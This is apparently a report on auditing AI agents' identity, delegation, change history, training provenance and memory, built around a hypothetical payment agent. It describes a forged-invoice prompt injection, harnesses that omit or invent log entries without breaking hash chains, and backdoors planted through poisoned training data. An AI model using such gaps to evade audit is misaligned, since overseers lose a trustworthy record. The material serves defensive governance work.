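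**Delegation to further agents.** Suppose the payment agent gives a currency broker's agent a token to convert 20 units, and the broker's agent gives a third agent a token to convert 10. Each token should permit less than the one before. A central server that issues every token can enforce this and revoke tokens easily, but every step takes longer. Token formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits let the holder produce a narrower token without contacting a server, which is faster. However, a service that checks tokens offline may keep accepting the third agent's token after the company revokes the payment agent's access.

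One remedy is to limit how many times an agent can use a token. A token that allows three conversions of at most 10 units each limits the company's loss to 30 units, however late the revocation arrives. But limiting each token does not limit the total across tokens, so several helpers could still each spend the same budget, as in the cases that Zhu and Wang's ledger prevents.

**An agent may serve several users with different permissions.** South imagines a finance director who adds an agent to a group chat. The agent can read salary records because she can, so it might reveal a salary to colleagues who aren't allowed to see it. OAuth was designed for a program that acts for one person, and South knows of no widely used protocol for an agent that serves a group.

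Some agents click through websites as a person would. This bypasses the interfaces where OAuth checks permissions, and the website may not be able to tell the agent from its user.

South's paper dates from October 2025 and reports no tests. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which published the paper, told NIST in March that the infrastructure for identity and access was "still maturing" and could not yet deliver results as detailed as people and agents expected. The foundation develops some of the standards the paper recommends, so it has an interest in their adoption and little reason to exaggerate their gaps.

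### NIST's ten tenets

In February 2026, Booth and colleagues asked industry how existing standards might need to change for AI agents. They received more than 600 responses. NIST drew on these for ten design principles, which it published on 27 October in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026) summarises them as a group:

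- Every agent has its own identity, separate from the people and systems it works for, and the organisation can trace it to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do is separate from what it decides to attempt.
- A record that the agent cannot alter, and that reveals tampering, covers its actions.

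NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets. Biometric Update gives the example of a *confused deputy*, a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its genuine authority. Suppose a forged invoice includes an instruction to change the printing firm's bank details, and the payment agent obeys. A log that named the agent would help an investigator afterwards. To prevent the change, the company would need to give the agent only the access its task requires, keep the policy outside the agent's control, and use a fixed rule to decide whether to allow the request.

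NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations with commercial products, followed by a practical guide with worked examples. The project may leave some gaps between organisations open because, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, though later versions may.

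The summary also does not solve the September problem. The company can trace the payment agent to the person who launched it in January, but cannot determine from that who is responsible for it in October.

### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) launched a framework specifically for AI agents in January 2026 and published an expanded version in May after receiving comments from more than 60 companies. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

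IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. It also recommends that a central system issue all identities, record their permissions and remove identities the company no longer needs. Permissions should be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable. The person who authorises an agent should not be able to give it more access than they have.

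Each identity should also belong to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. If the payment agent's identity belonged to the accounts department, the department would remain accountable after its head left, but there might be no particular person in charge. If the identity belonged to a supervising agent, the company would still have to find out who was responsible for that supervisor.

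The head of accounts loses all her access when she leaves in September. If the company applied the rule about the authorising person's own access continuously, the agent would lose its access too. But IMDA describes a limit on what a person may grant, and does not explain what happens to the grant when that person's own access ends.

The May version adds advice on managing changes, because a small change can have a large effect in a complex system. It also suggests monitoring how often and how quickly people override an agent. A manager who approves every payment within two seconds, for example, may have stopped reading them.

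Case studies in the framework show how companies limit what agents can do. Dayos, a software company, sorts its internal IT requests into three tiers by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, and a sample of its work is checked every two weeks. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed solution. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include changes to permissions and security. Under a similar rule, the payment agent could not give itself the tool for editing bank details.

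By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD allows agents in other companies' software to work only within that software. This avoids many of the problems of delegation across organisations, but it also prevents the agents from doing tasks that need data from several systems. The companies supplied these accounts themselves, and the two case studies give no figures for errors or incidents that the limits prevented.

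### The payment agent's year under these standards

The table shows whether each standard calls for a specific response to each event. "Required" applies only to organisations bound by the standard, which are federal agencies for accreditation and companies that claim to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. The table uses Biometric Update's summary of the tenets.

| Event | Federal accreditation | NIST AI framework | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST tenets | Singapore |
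|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: creation | Required | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| March: new tool | Required if significant | Recommended | Required | Recommended | Recommended |
| May: new model | Required if significant | Recommended | Required | Absent | Recommended |
| July: second copy | Required if significant | Absent | Absent | Recommended | Recommended |
| September: owner leaves | Required when a new authorising official takes over | Recommended in general terms | Required in general terms | Absent | Recommended in general terms |
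| December: retirement | Required | Recommended | Absent as a separate control | Recommended | Recommended |

OAuth and SCIM would be marked "absent" in every row, because they provide ways to grant and remove access but do not require anyone to use them.

In July, the answer depends on whether the standard deals with AI systems or with the identities of individual agents. The AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001 deal with systems, so a second copy of the same system need not count as another one. The NIST tenets and the Singapore framework deal with the identities of individual agents, so the copy should have its own identity. None of the five would prevent the two copies from receiving 100 units each.

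The standard calls for clear responsibility in general terms, but it does not specify what happens to the agent in September, when nobody is responsible for it. Suspending the agent on its owner's last day would fill this gap. An owner field like the one in the experimental SCIM extension could identify which agent to suspend, and a rule modelled on the federal triggers could require a review before it resumes work.

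## How could every step in a system's history be proved legitimate?

A company's procedures do not show that its staff followed them, so an auditor needs evidence about the changes themselves. Suppose a supplier disputes one of the payment agent's payments in November, and the auditor asks the company to prove that the agent reached its current form only through legitimate steps. The proof would have to cover every change since January.

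*Proof by induction* divides this task into single steps. Let X₀ be the agent's state in January, X₁ its state after the first change, and so on up to its current state, Xₙ. Let L(X) mean that the agent got all its parts and all its authority legitimately. Then:

if L(X₀) is true, and L(Xₖ) implies L(Xₖ₊₁) for every k from 0 to n − 1, then L(Xₙ) is true

If the January state was legitimate and the March change preserved legitimacy, the March state was legitimate too. The same reasoning applies to the May and July changes. For each step, the auditor needs only the state before, the state after and the evidence for the change. If the company changes the agent again, the auditor can keep the earlier results and check one more step.

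The logic is simple, but its premises are hard to establish. The first depends on whether someone was entitled to create the agent and give it authority. The second must hold for every step. If the company cannot show that the March change was legitimate, it cannot prove that the later steps were legitimate either, even if the May change followed every rule.

### An idea from bookkeeping

Computer security researchers used this argument long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, most of them worked on keeping information secret. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that businesses mainly need their data to be correct, and based a security policy on commercial practice.

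In their model, protected data may change only through *transformation procedures*, which are programs that someone has certified to turn valid records into other valid records. For example, a program that moves 30 units between two accounts must subtract 30 from one and add 30 to the other. A separate procedure verifies that the records are valid at the start. If they are, and only certified procedures change them afterwards, they remain valid.

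The system also enforces a list of who may run which procedure on which data. A clerk who opened the accounts in a text editor and corrected a figure would break the policy even if the new figure was right. The person who certifies a procedure may not run it, and the company divides sensitive tasks among several people, so whoever orders goods does not also approve the payment. Each procedure must write enough information to a permanent log for an auditor to reconstruct what it did. The paper prompted a workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

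The company could apply the same policy to the payment agent by letting engineers replace its model only through a certified procedure. Certifying that procedure would be harder than certifying a bookkeeping program, because there is a definite rule for whether accounts balance but none for whether a new language model is acceptable. Someone has to judge each replacement, so the auditor needs evidence about that judgement. A *witness* is a bundle of signed evidence offered to show that one step was legitimate.

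### A chain of three changes

A witness needs digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) uses one to record a person's decision about whether a halted agent may resume. The system supplies the evidence, the person adds a decision and reasons, and the signature covers all three. The system cannot forge the decision without the person's key, and nobody can later swap the evidence without invalidating the signature. Signatures made before the company revokes a person's right to sign remain valid, so an approval that the head of accounts signed in March would still count after she left in September.

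Signatures protect each record separately. To protect their order, the company can link them by their hashes, as Faramesh does with its decisions:

hashₖ = Hash(recordₖ, hashₖ₋₁)

The table shows such a chain for the payment agent. In this example, the company's rules let the security manager approve new models and the head of accounts approve the other changes. The hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

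| Record | Change | Signed by | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Create the agent with 100 units | Head of accounts | None | 4c1f |
| March | Add the tool for bank details | Head of accounts | 4c1f | b25d |
| May | Replace the model | Security manager | b25d | 7e90 |
| July | Start a second copy and divide the budget | Head of accounts | 7e90 | 03aa |

If an engineer edits the May record to name a different model, the record's hash is no longer 7e90. It then doesn't match the previous hash in the July record, and the security manager's signature also fails. If the engineer deletes the May record instead, the July record refers to a hash that no remaining record has. Swapping the March and May records also breaks the links.

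Deleting the July record, by contrast, leaves the other three in an unbroken chain, because no later record refers to it. As with Faramesh's log, an auditor can detect the deletion only with outside information, such as a separate copy of the latest hash. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several existing ways of protecting logs, including public transparency logs and blockchains. These methods rest on different assumptions about whom the auditor can trust.

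A genuine record can also contain too little. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent queried a database but omits the query and the answer. Similarly, a signed entry containing only "model replaced" would not help an auditor establish whether the security manager had approved the model the engineer installed.

### Changes that nobody recorded

An engineer could replace the model for a week, put the old one back and record neither change. The chain of records would still be unbroken and every signature valid, because nobody would have altered the existing records.

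Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no method of reading the company's own records can solve this problem. Two different histories could produce the same records. In one, the company made only the recorded changes, all of them legitimate. In the other, it also made the August change. Any method that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both cases. Whether that verdict is "every change was legitimate" or "some change was illegitimate", it would be wrong in one of them. The method can therefore safely conclude only that the records cannot settle the matter. Stronger signatures would not help, because the unrecorded change would not affect them either.

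An auditor therefore needs a record that the company cannot alter and that would show any violation. For example, the model's supplier might log which model answered each request, and the auditor could compare that log with the chain. Disproving the company's claim takes less evidence, because one authenticated change without the required approval is enough if the record of approvals is complete. Zhao illustrates the method with invented records of an agent that sends emails, but did not test it.

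Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how well outsiders can check agents' records. The *harness*, the software that runs an agent, usually also writes its log. They added a hash chain to one harness's log, then made the harness omit one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

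Logs can also have gaps when no one is dishonest. In 19 of 28 runs, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omitted from its log tool calls that the model had made. It had rejected the replies containing those calls, and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections.

Careful reading did not make up for these weaknesses. Dai and colleagues made one alteration in each of 115 records and asked people and language models whether each record was genuine. One model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. Three human readers, judging by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records. By contrast, comparing records with a second log kept outside the harness detected 64 of 66 alterations in a separate set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

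These experiments concern logs of what agents did during short coding tasks, not year-long records of changes to the agents themselves. In both cases, though, a log that looks complete is weak evidence if only the party under examination wrote it.

### The Cognitive Continuity Test

Even if the auditor has every record, someone has to decide whether each one shows a legitimate step. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. The procedure takes the agent's state before a change, its proposed state afterwards and a witness for the change, and returns one of three verdicts.

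The stored state has seven parts: the history of events, the memory drawn from it, the agent's knowledge, its beliefs and the reasons for them, its relationships, the rules that govern it, and its description of itself. The model's weights and the software that runs it are not part of the state.

The witness for the May change would contain:

1. a hash of the agent's state before the change
2. a list of the exact changes
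3. signatures from the people who authorised them, with their roles and the limits of their authority
4. the supporting evidence, such as test results
5. the findings of any outside evaluators
6. a signed receipt from the storage service

The receipt confirms only that the service has stored the proposed version. It does not approve the version or put it into use.

The test first looks up the policy that was in force before the March change. The old state contains that policy's name, version and hash, so the company cannot later judge the change by a more convenient policy. The test then applies the listed changes to the old state and compares the result with the proposed state. If an engineer has added an unlisted change, the two will differ.

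Eight further checks cover different parts of the change. The examples show how each could fail for the payment agent.

| Check | What must be true | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The change starts from the right earlier state, and the receipt matches | In May, an engineer starts from the January version and loses the March change |
| Authority | People with the necessary rights signed for every change | The signer has no right to approve new models |
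| Provenance | All required evidence is present and matches its hash | The test report differs from the one that the witness names |
| History | Past events stay in order, unless an authorised deletion leaves a marker | The record of a disputed payment disappears |
| Time | Nothing carries a date earlier than when the agent acquired it | The agent claims to have had a June fraud warning in April |
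| Beliefs | Evidence supports every new or changed belief, and the old one stays on record | The agent rewrites its past view of a supplier to look as if it had always been suspicious |
| Relationships | Records of real dealings support any change in trust | The agent gives a supplier trusted status after one invoice, though the policy requires ten |
| Norms | The change respects the limits on amending the agent's rules | A manager deletes a spending limit that the policy says nobody may delete |

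The last example shows why signatures and lineage are not enough. The manager may have the right to amend rules in general, and all the signatures and hashes may be correct, but this particular amendment is forbidden.

Each check passes, fails or remains unknown. The verdict follows from the results:

- **Invalid:** at least one check fails.
- **Indeterminate:** no check fails, but at least one remains unknown.
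- **Valid:** every check passes.

If the company has lost the security manager's approval for the May change, the verdict is "indeterminate". If the approval came from someone who had no right to give it, the verdict is "invalid", even if other evidence is missing. A company should not treat an indeterminate step as a lesser offence and let the agent carry on, because it could then benefit from losing a bad approval instead of submitting it. Under He and Yu's rules, only a valid version may go into use. The inductive proof also needs every step to be valid, because an indeterminate one leaves a gap.

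The date of a signature needs separate evidence. Someone who stole the head of accounts' key in October could sign an approval and date it March. The signer's own statement of the time cannot rule this out, as He and Yu point out, so the date must come from a source the signer does not control.

### Why inspecting the agent is not enough

He and Yu prove that examining an agent after a change, without checking the paperwork, cannot show whether anyone authorised the change.

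Suppose two engineers prepare the same replacement for the payment agent in May. The first has the security manager's approval. The second has a signature from someone whom the company has barred from approving models. The two replacements contain exactly the same data, s. A test that examines only the data must treat them alike:

probability of accepting the authorised change = probability of accepting the unauthorised change = Pr(test accepts s)

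If the test never accepts the unauthorised replacement, it never accepts the authorised one either. A cleverer test, or one that makes some choices at random, has the same problem. So does a test of the agent's behaviour, if both replacements respond in the same way.

The company could make the two states differ by storing the approval inside the agent's state, and this would work if the second engineer could not copy it. But the inspector would then be relying on evidence about the change, stored in the state, which is the kind of evidence a witness provides. The proof requires some information that separates the two cases, but that information need not be in He and Yu's format.

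A witness cannot show which of two running copies of an agent is the authorised one. If a thief copies the agent along with its complete, genuine records, the test will correctly find that the recorded changes were valid. Identifying the authorised copy requires a check on the live system, such as Zhu and Wang's ledger of active versions.

### What survives a long chain

He and Yu also extend their test by induction to a whole lineage, for properties that are *transitive*. For example, if the March version preserves all the history in the January version, and the May version preserves all the history in the March version, then the May version preserves all the January history too. The same applies after any number of steps.

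Similarity is not transitive, so small permitted changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the share of forged invoices that the payment agent detects may fall by up to 2 percentage points with each new version. After ten changes, it could be 20 points lower, although each change stayed within the limit. To prevent this, the company would have to compare each version with a fixed standard as well as with its predecessor.

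Rules can erode in the same way. The test shows that a protected rule survives the whole lineage only if the policy in force at every step protects it. If one policy lets the company remove that protection, the next change can delete the rule, and both steps will be valid.

He and Yu's proof that a "valid" verdict is correct also assumes that the cryptography is secure, the software applies changes exactly as specified, every built-in check is correct, and the outside evaluators are right. A signature shows which evaluator approved the new model, but not whether the approval was sound.

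### How the test performed

He and Yu wrote a program that generates records of changes, sorted into 24 families. Ten families cover legitimate changes, such as learning a fact or correcting an error. Ten cover invalid changes, such as inventing a past event or hiding an old one. In the other four, some necessary evidence is missing or in conflict.

The main comparison, shown in the table, ran the full test and three simpler methods on 576 records kept separate from those used to tune the simpler methods. The full test gave the expected verdict on all 240 valid, 240 invalid and 96 indeterminate records.

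| Method | Valid changes accepted | Invalid changes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the wording of the old and new states | 78.8% | 60% |
| Compare the memories in the two states | 100% | 100% |
| Check lineage only | 100% | 80% |
| Full test | 100% | 0% |

Similarity of wording was a poor guide to whether a change was permitted. The check that compared wording rejected 51 of the 240 legitimate changes, because learning can alter a state a great deal, and accepted 144 of the 240 invalid ones. The lineage check detected only stale versions and forged receipts, so it accepted the other eight families of invalid changes.

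These results show that the program follows its specification on synthetic records. The generator produced the expected verdicts using the same policy that the test applied. He and Yu do not claim that the test would outperform another system with access to the same evidence. One such system is in-toto, a 2019 framework that uses signed records to show that authorised people carried out each stage in producing a piece of software. No one has yet compared the test with in-toto on agents.

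The experiment leaves some cases open, including the May change. The "model replacement" family only changes the name of an invented model in a record. He and Yu ran no model before or after a replacement, so they did not measure whether an agent's behaviour stays the same after one. They also gave the program the correct policy directly, because they have specified but not built the lookup of historical policies.

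Speed is unlikely to be a problem for changes as rare as the payment agent's. The median time for a small change was 6.21 milliseconds. The largest witness, with 256 changes, 256 pieces of evidence and 32 outside findings, took 173 milliseconds. All 18,000 timed runs used valid changes, with the evidence already in the computer's memory. The times don't include fetching evidence, storing the new version or waiting for an evaluator.

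### Do fixed steps produce better records?

Agbedo and Qu (2026), in *State-Machine Governance of Adaptive Enforcement*, compared a strict procedure for making changes with a looser one. Their example is a security system in which an AI recommends changes to network protection. The system has three states: Monitor, Alert and Enforce. Under the strict procedure, it may move between them only along permitted paths, after checks on identity and evidence. It then verifies that the change took effect and, if it did not, tries to restore the earlier state.

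The test ran 36 scenarios under both procedures, with the same starting state, data and AI recommendation each time. Each run received a "Control" score from 0 to 1, the average of four measures: whether the records showed the change, whether they named who made it, whether they contained all the required fields, and whether any necessary reversal finished within a minute. The strict procedure averaged 0.972 and the looser one 0.720. The strict procedure scored higher in 26 scenarios, tied in nine and scored lower in one.

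Part of this difference may come from the scoring. Agbedo and Qu scored the two procedures by somewhat different rules, and three of the four measures concern record-keeping, so one missing record can lower all three. The "operators" in the looser procedure were scripts written to behave cautiously, hastily or normally, and the security products were simulated. Most scenarios needed no reversal and automatically received full marks for reversal. In the four scenarios where a reversal was timed, the strict procedure met the limit three times and the looser one once.

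The scenario that the strict procedure lost is the most useful for designing a log. Someone who had not proved their identity tried to move the system from Alert to Enforce. The strict procedure correctly refused but kept no record of the attempt, so it scored zero on the three record-keeping measures. An inductive proof would not need that record, because a refused change is not a step in the system's history, but an investigator would still want it. For example, an auditor should know if an engineer was refused three times before somebody approved giving the payment agent the bank-details tool.

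### Small errors over many steps

A proof by induction needs every step to hold, so small chances of error add up. Let p be the chance that a step is illegitimate but passes the test anyway. If the steps are independent, the chance that this never happens in n steps is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one change in a hundred is illegitimate, and the test misses one in a hundred of those. Then p is 1 in 10,000.

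| Number of steps | Chance that all are legitimate, if all passed as valid |
|---|---|
| 5 | 99.95% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% |

The payment agent's few major changes cause no difficulty. But the Cognitive Continuity Test also treats a new memory or belief as a step, and an agent that saved 137 a day would take about 50,000 steps in a year. On average, about five of those steps would be illegitimate but go undetected. Most of the five might be harmless, but the company could no longer claim that every step was legitimate.

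Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an evaluator that misses one kind of change may miss it every time. Even without independence, the chance of at least one undetected illegitimate step is no more than n × p. That limit is 10% for 1,000 steps but 500% for 50,000, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%.

Counting fewer changes as steps would help. Qin and colleagues' fixed boundary lets a robot learn without a new approval each time, though the proof covers only the boundary, not what the robot learned. A second, independent test would help more. If each test missed one illegitimate change in a hundred, the two together would miss one in 10,000, and the chance of completing 50,000 steps with no undetected illegitimate change would rise from 0.7% to about 95%. As with the evaluators in proof-derived authorisation, the improvement would be much smaller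 if both tests relied on the same faulty evidence.

Repeating Clark and Wilson's initial check from time to time would find some accumulated errors, such as a wrong account number, but not a missing approval, because the agent's state may look the same with or without one.

To have a 99% chance of no undetected illegitimate step in 50,000, the company would need p to be about 1 in 5 million. If one change in a hundred is illegitimate, the test could miss no more than about 1 in 50,000 of those. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would have to test roughly 150,000 illegitimate changes, drawn at random from real use, and miss none. He and Yu's full set of held-out records contained 672 invalid changes, and the test missed none. Even if those had been a random sample of real changes, they would rule out only miss rates above about 1 in 225.

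## Which parts of an AI system's history are hardest to prove?

The Cognitive Continuity Test leaves out a model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. When the company replaces the payment agent's model in May, a witness can show that the security manager approved the new model, but not how its developer produced it. Training is hard to prove because it takes a huge number of steps, usually on someone else's computers. The agent's memory and its reasons for particular decisions are hard to prove because the evidence may never have existed or the agent may have discarded it.

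### What a proof of training would have to show

Training starts from initial weights and changes them in small steps. At each step, a program measures the model's errors on a batch of data and adjusts the weights to reduce them:

θₜ₊₁ = Update(θₜ, batchₜ, settingsₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights after t steps. To prove that the final weights came from an approved procedure and approved data, the developer would have to establish the starting weights, program, settings, and the batches and their order, and then show that it carried out every update correctly. If it secretly added poisoned data to some batches, the model could acquire a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular input.

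### Running the training again

An auditor can check training by repeating parts of it. In *proof-of-learning*, a 2021 method, the developer saves the model's weights at intervals, and a verifier re-runs some of the training between these checkpoints. The verifier has to tolerate small differences in the results, because different chips add numbers in different orders and so round them differently. Other researchers soon showed how to exploit this tolerance to forge proofs.

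*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences that arise when different chips run the same training. The trainer calculates more precisely than the final model requires and rounds the result after each layer of the network. Two chips may still round a borderline result in opposite directions, so the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor does the same. If both trained correctly, they end up with identical weights. If the hashes of their weights differ, they search for the first checkpoint where they diverged by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten comparisons for 1,024 checkpoints.

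The largest model Srivastava and colleagues tested was GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, which they trained further on Shakespeare. The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and the auditor 1.3 to 1.7 times. A trainer that knew which chip the auditor would use could manipulate the borderline choices. With n such choices, it could pick from up to 2ⁿ slightly different models. The researchers argue that this would not let it plant a backdoor of its choice, because every candidate still comes from the approved data and settings. They leave the full effect of such manipulation to later work.

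Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, replace the trusted auditor with competing trainers. A client gives the same job to at least two companies. If their results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which they disagree, then the first operation within that step, and recalculates only that operation. The trainers save N checkpoints and re-run only the disputed segment, saving N more within it, and so on. The share of training that they have to repeat is

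1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1)

or about 5% for 20 checkpoints.

The software makes every chip add numbers in the same order. Training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this way took about 60% longer, and the client must pay for at least two runs. The referee accepts the right result as long as at least one trainer is honest, but it will accept a wrong one if they are all dishonest.

Re-running the training also requires the developer to share its data and starting weights. A company that buys access to a model over the internet is unlikely to get either.

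### Proving the training without revealing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the secrets behind it. The developer first publishes a *commitment* to its data and weights, a code that fixes them without disclosing them. It then expresses each training step as a set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy those equations.

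Such proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems, and the largest model in the comparison whose training steps had been proved was an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. The system that did this, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove one step and 130 milliseconds to verify it. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take 102 days. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a faster system, zkDL, which took tens of seconds for a network of about the same size. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the work they prove.

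Liang and colleagues' own system handles larger models because, despite its name, it does not prove how the models were trained. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses test questions, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the model's score on those questions. Liang and colleagues estimated that the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, by timing the main operations separately on artificial inputs and adding up the times.

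The company could use such a proof to verify how well the May model recognises a set of forged invoices, even if the supplier kept the weights secret. But a model with a backdoor could get the same score, unless the auditor happened to test the input that triggers the backdoor.

Even a full proof of training does little to establish the quality of the data. *ZKBoost* (2026), which covers a type of model built from decision trees, defines such a proof as showing that the developer knows a dataset from which the stated algorithm produces the model. Someone else has to judge whether that dataset was the approved one. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which proposes certificates for how well a model performs on new data, explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the dataset before committing to it.

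Three designs address parts of this problem:

- *ZKPROV* (2025) adds a proof that a designated authority authenticated the dataset.
- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) ties the proof to a data policy, so it fails if the developer uses a forbidden sample or skips an update.
- ZkAudit, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes, lets auditors put further questions to the committed data later, such as whether it contains a particular document.

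All three still depend on whoever approved the data or wrote the policy.

### Trusting the chip

A *trusted execution environment* is a protected area of a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including from the machine's owner. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a built-in key, producing a signed report called an *attestation*. If the program also records hashes of the training data and the final weights, the attestation can link the program, data and weights without anyone having to repeat the training.

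Srivastava and colleagues mention NVIDIA's H100 chip as an example. They say that training is slower in the protected area, but not by how much. They also warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the key from even one chip, since the attacker could then sign reports about training that never took place.

The table lists the largest model for which these sources give a cost.

| Method | Largest model | Cost | Main weakness |
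|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running with recorded rounding | 117 million parameters | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual training time, plus the auditor's run | The auditor needs the data and must be trustworthy |
| Competing trainers | 1 billion parameters | About 60% more time per run, and at least two runs | All the trainers may be dishonest |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds per step | The developer may have forged the data beforehand |
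| Trusted hardware | No figure | Slower training, by an unstated amount | One stolen key is enough to forge reports |

A model with 70 billion parameters is 70 times as large as the largest in the table and about 7,000 times as large as the one in the zero-knowledge proof. For the May model, the company will probably have to rely on its own tests and the developer's signed statement. It also has to trust that the supplier runs the same weights every day. Zero-knowledge proofs can show which model produced an answer, but one system cited by Arun and colleagues took more than a minute to prove a single pass through a model with 125 million parameters.

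### What a memory record should contain

The company has more control over the agent's memory, which it can design to keep evidence. *Always-On Agents* describes each item in memory as a record with eight fields:

s = ⟨v, a, c, m, p, r, k, τ⟩

Suppose that on 8 April the purchasing manager tells the payment agent to pay the printing firm as soon as its invoices arrive, without first matching them to orders. A full record of this instruction would look like this:

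| Field | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Content | Pay the printing firm on arrival, without matching orders |
| a | Authority | The purchasing manager's right to set payment terms |
| c | Scope | Only this agent and this supplier |
| m | How it may change | A later instruction may replace it |
| p | Source and any later processing | The manager's message of 8 April |
| r | Link to its effects | The payments the agent made because of it |
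| k | Type of item | A policy, as opposed to evidence or a preference |
| τ | Place in the order of events | After the March tool change |

According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly store only the content. The authority field is often impossible to fill in afterwards. The survey cites an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's authorisation.

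### How a withdrawn instruction survives

Agents summarise their notes to save space, and a summary can outlive the instruction it came from:

1. At the end of April, the agent condenses the month's notes on the printing firm into one line, "Reliable supplier, pay on arrival."
2. On 10 June, the manager withdraws the instruction after finding an invoice for goods that never came. The company deletes the April record from the agent's memory.
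3. On 5 August, the firm sends an invoice for 20 units that matches no order. The agent finds the summary in its memory and pays.

The payment passes the check because the firm is an approved supplier, the amount is below 25 units and enough money remains. The summary preserves the content of the instruction but not its authority or source. When the company deleted the original in June, it therefore had no link to follow to the summary. In November, an auditor may find the summary but cannot tell who was behind it or list the other payments it influenced.

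Summarising can also make weak evidence look stronger. If the agent combines ten notes that all go back to one email from the supplier, the summary may read as though ten separate sources agreed.

The summary could instead keep a link to every record it came from. When the manager withdrew the instruction, the system would block the summary, write a new one from the remaining records and check it before using it. *Always-On Agents* reports that a system of this kind almost eliminated the use of invalidated memories. This approach works only if the links are saved when the summary is first written, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them from its wording.

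Links can show that the agent retrieved the summary before paying, but not that the summary caused the payment, since the agent might have paid without it.

### Which memory operations researchers have neglected

*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works, mostly from 2023 to June 2026, by which of ten operations they covered. A work could count towards several operations.

| Operation | Works | Operation | Works |
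|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving | 269 | Auditing | 88 |
| Writing | 200 | Validating | 87 |
| Acting | 141 | Observing | 68 |
| Organising | 128 | Forgetting | 66 |
| Updating | 127 | Rolling back | 27 |

Rolling back means undoing the effects of a bad record. None of the 27 works on rollback reported how often recovery succeeded after such a record had done damage, or what resources it required. That count also combines three tasks of very different difficulty: restoring an old fact in memory, repairing a half-finished task, and reversing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Many systems "forget" old memories only by giving them a lower priority, so a suitable question can still bring them back. Authority was the least studied of six properties of stored information, with 72 works.

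One person classified the works, and a second independently classified 236 of them. They agreed on 82% of the individual judgements about operations. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.58, usually considered moderate. Of the 19 works that either person marked for rollback, they agreed on only 11. The exact figure of 27 is therefore uncertain, but the gap between 27 and 269 is too large to be explained by such disagreements. The survey also searched specifically for work on rollback, deletion and authority, which makes the low numbers more convincing.

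### How much of a decision record can a company fill in?

Even with perfect memory records, the company may not be able to explain why the agent chose to make a payment. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares how much of a six-part decision record different kinds of system can supply. In the table, "yes" means that a system's design produces the information without extra logging, and "partly" means that it needs additional tools. "No" means that no amount of logging would recover the information, and "hidden" means that it exists inside the system but nobody can extract it.

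| Part of the record | Rule engine | System of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information available for the decision | Yes | Partly |
| Logic that led to the decision | Yes | Hidden |
| Thresholds between one outcome and another | Yes | No |
| Signs of the decision's quality | Yes | Hidden |
| Interventions by someone with authority | Yes | No |
| Order of events, protected against tampering | Partly | Partly |
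| Share of parts marked "yes" | 0.83 | 0.00 |

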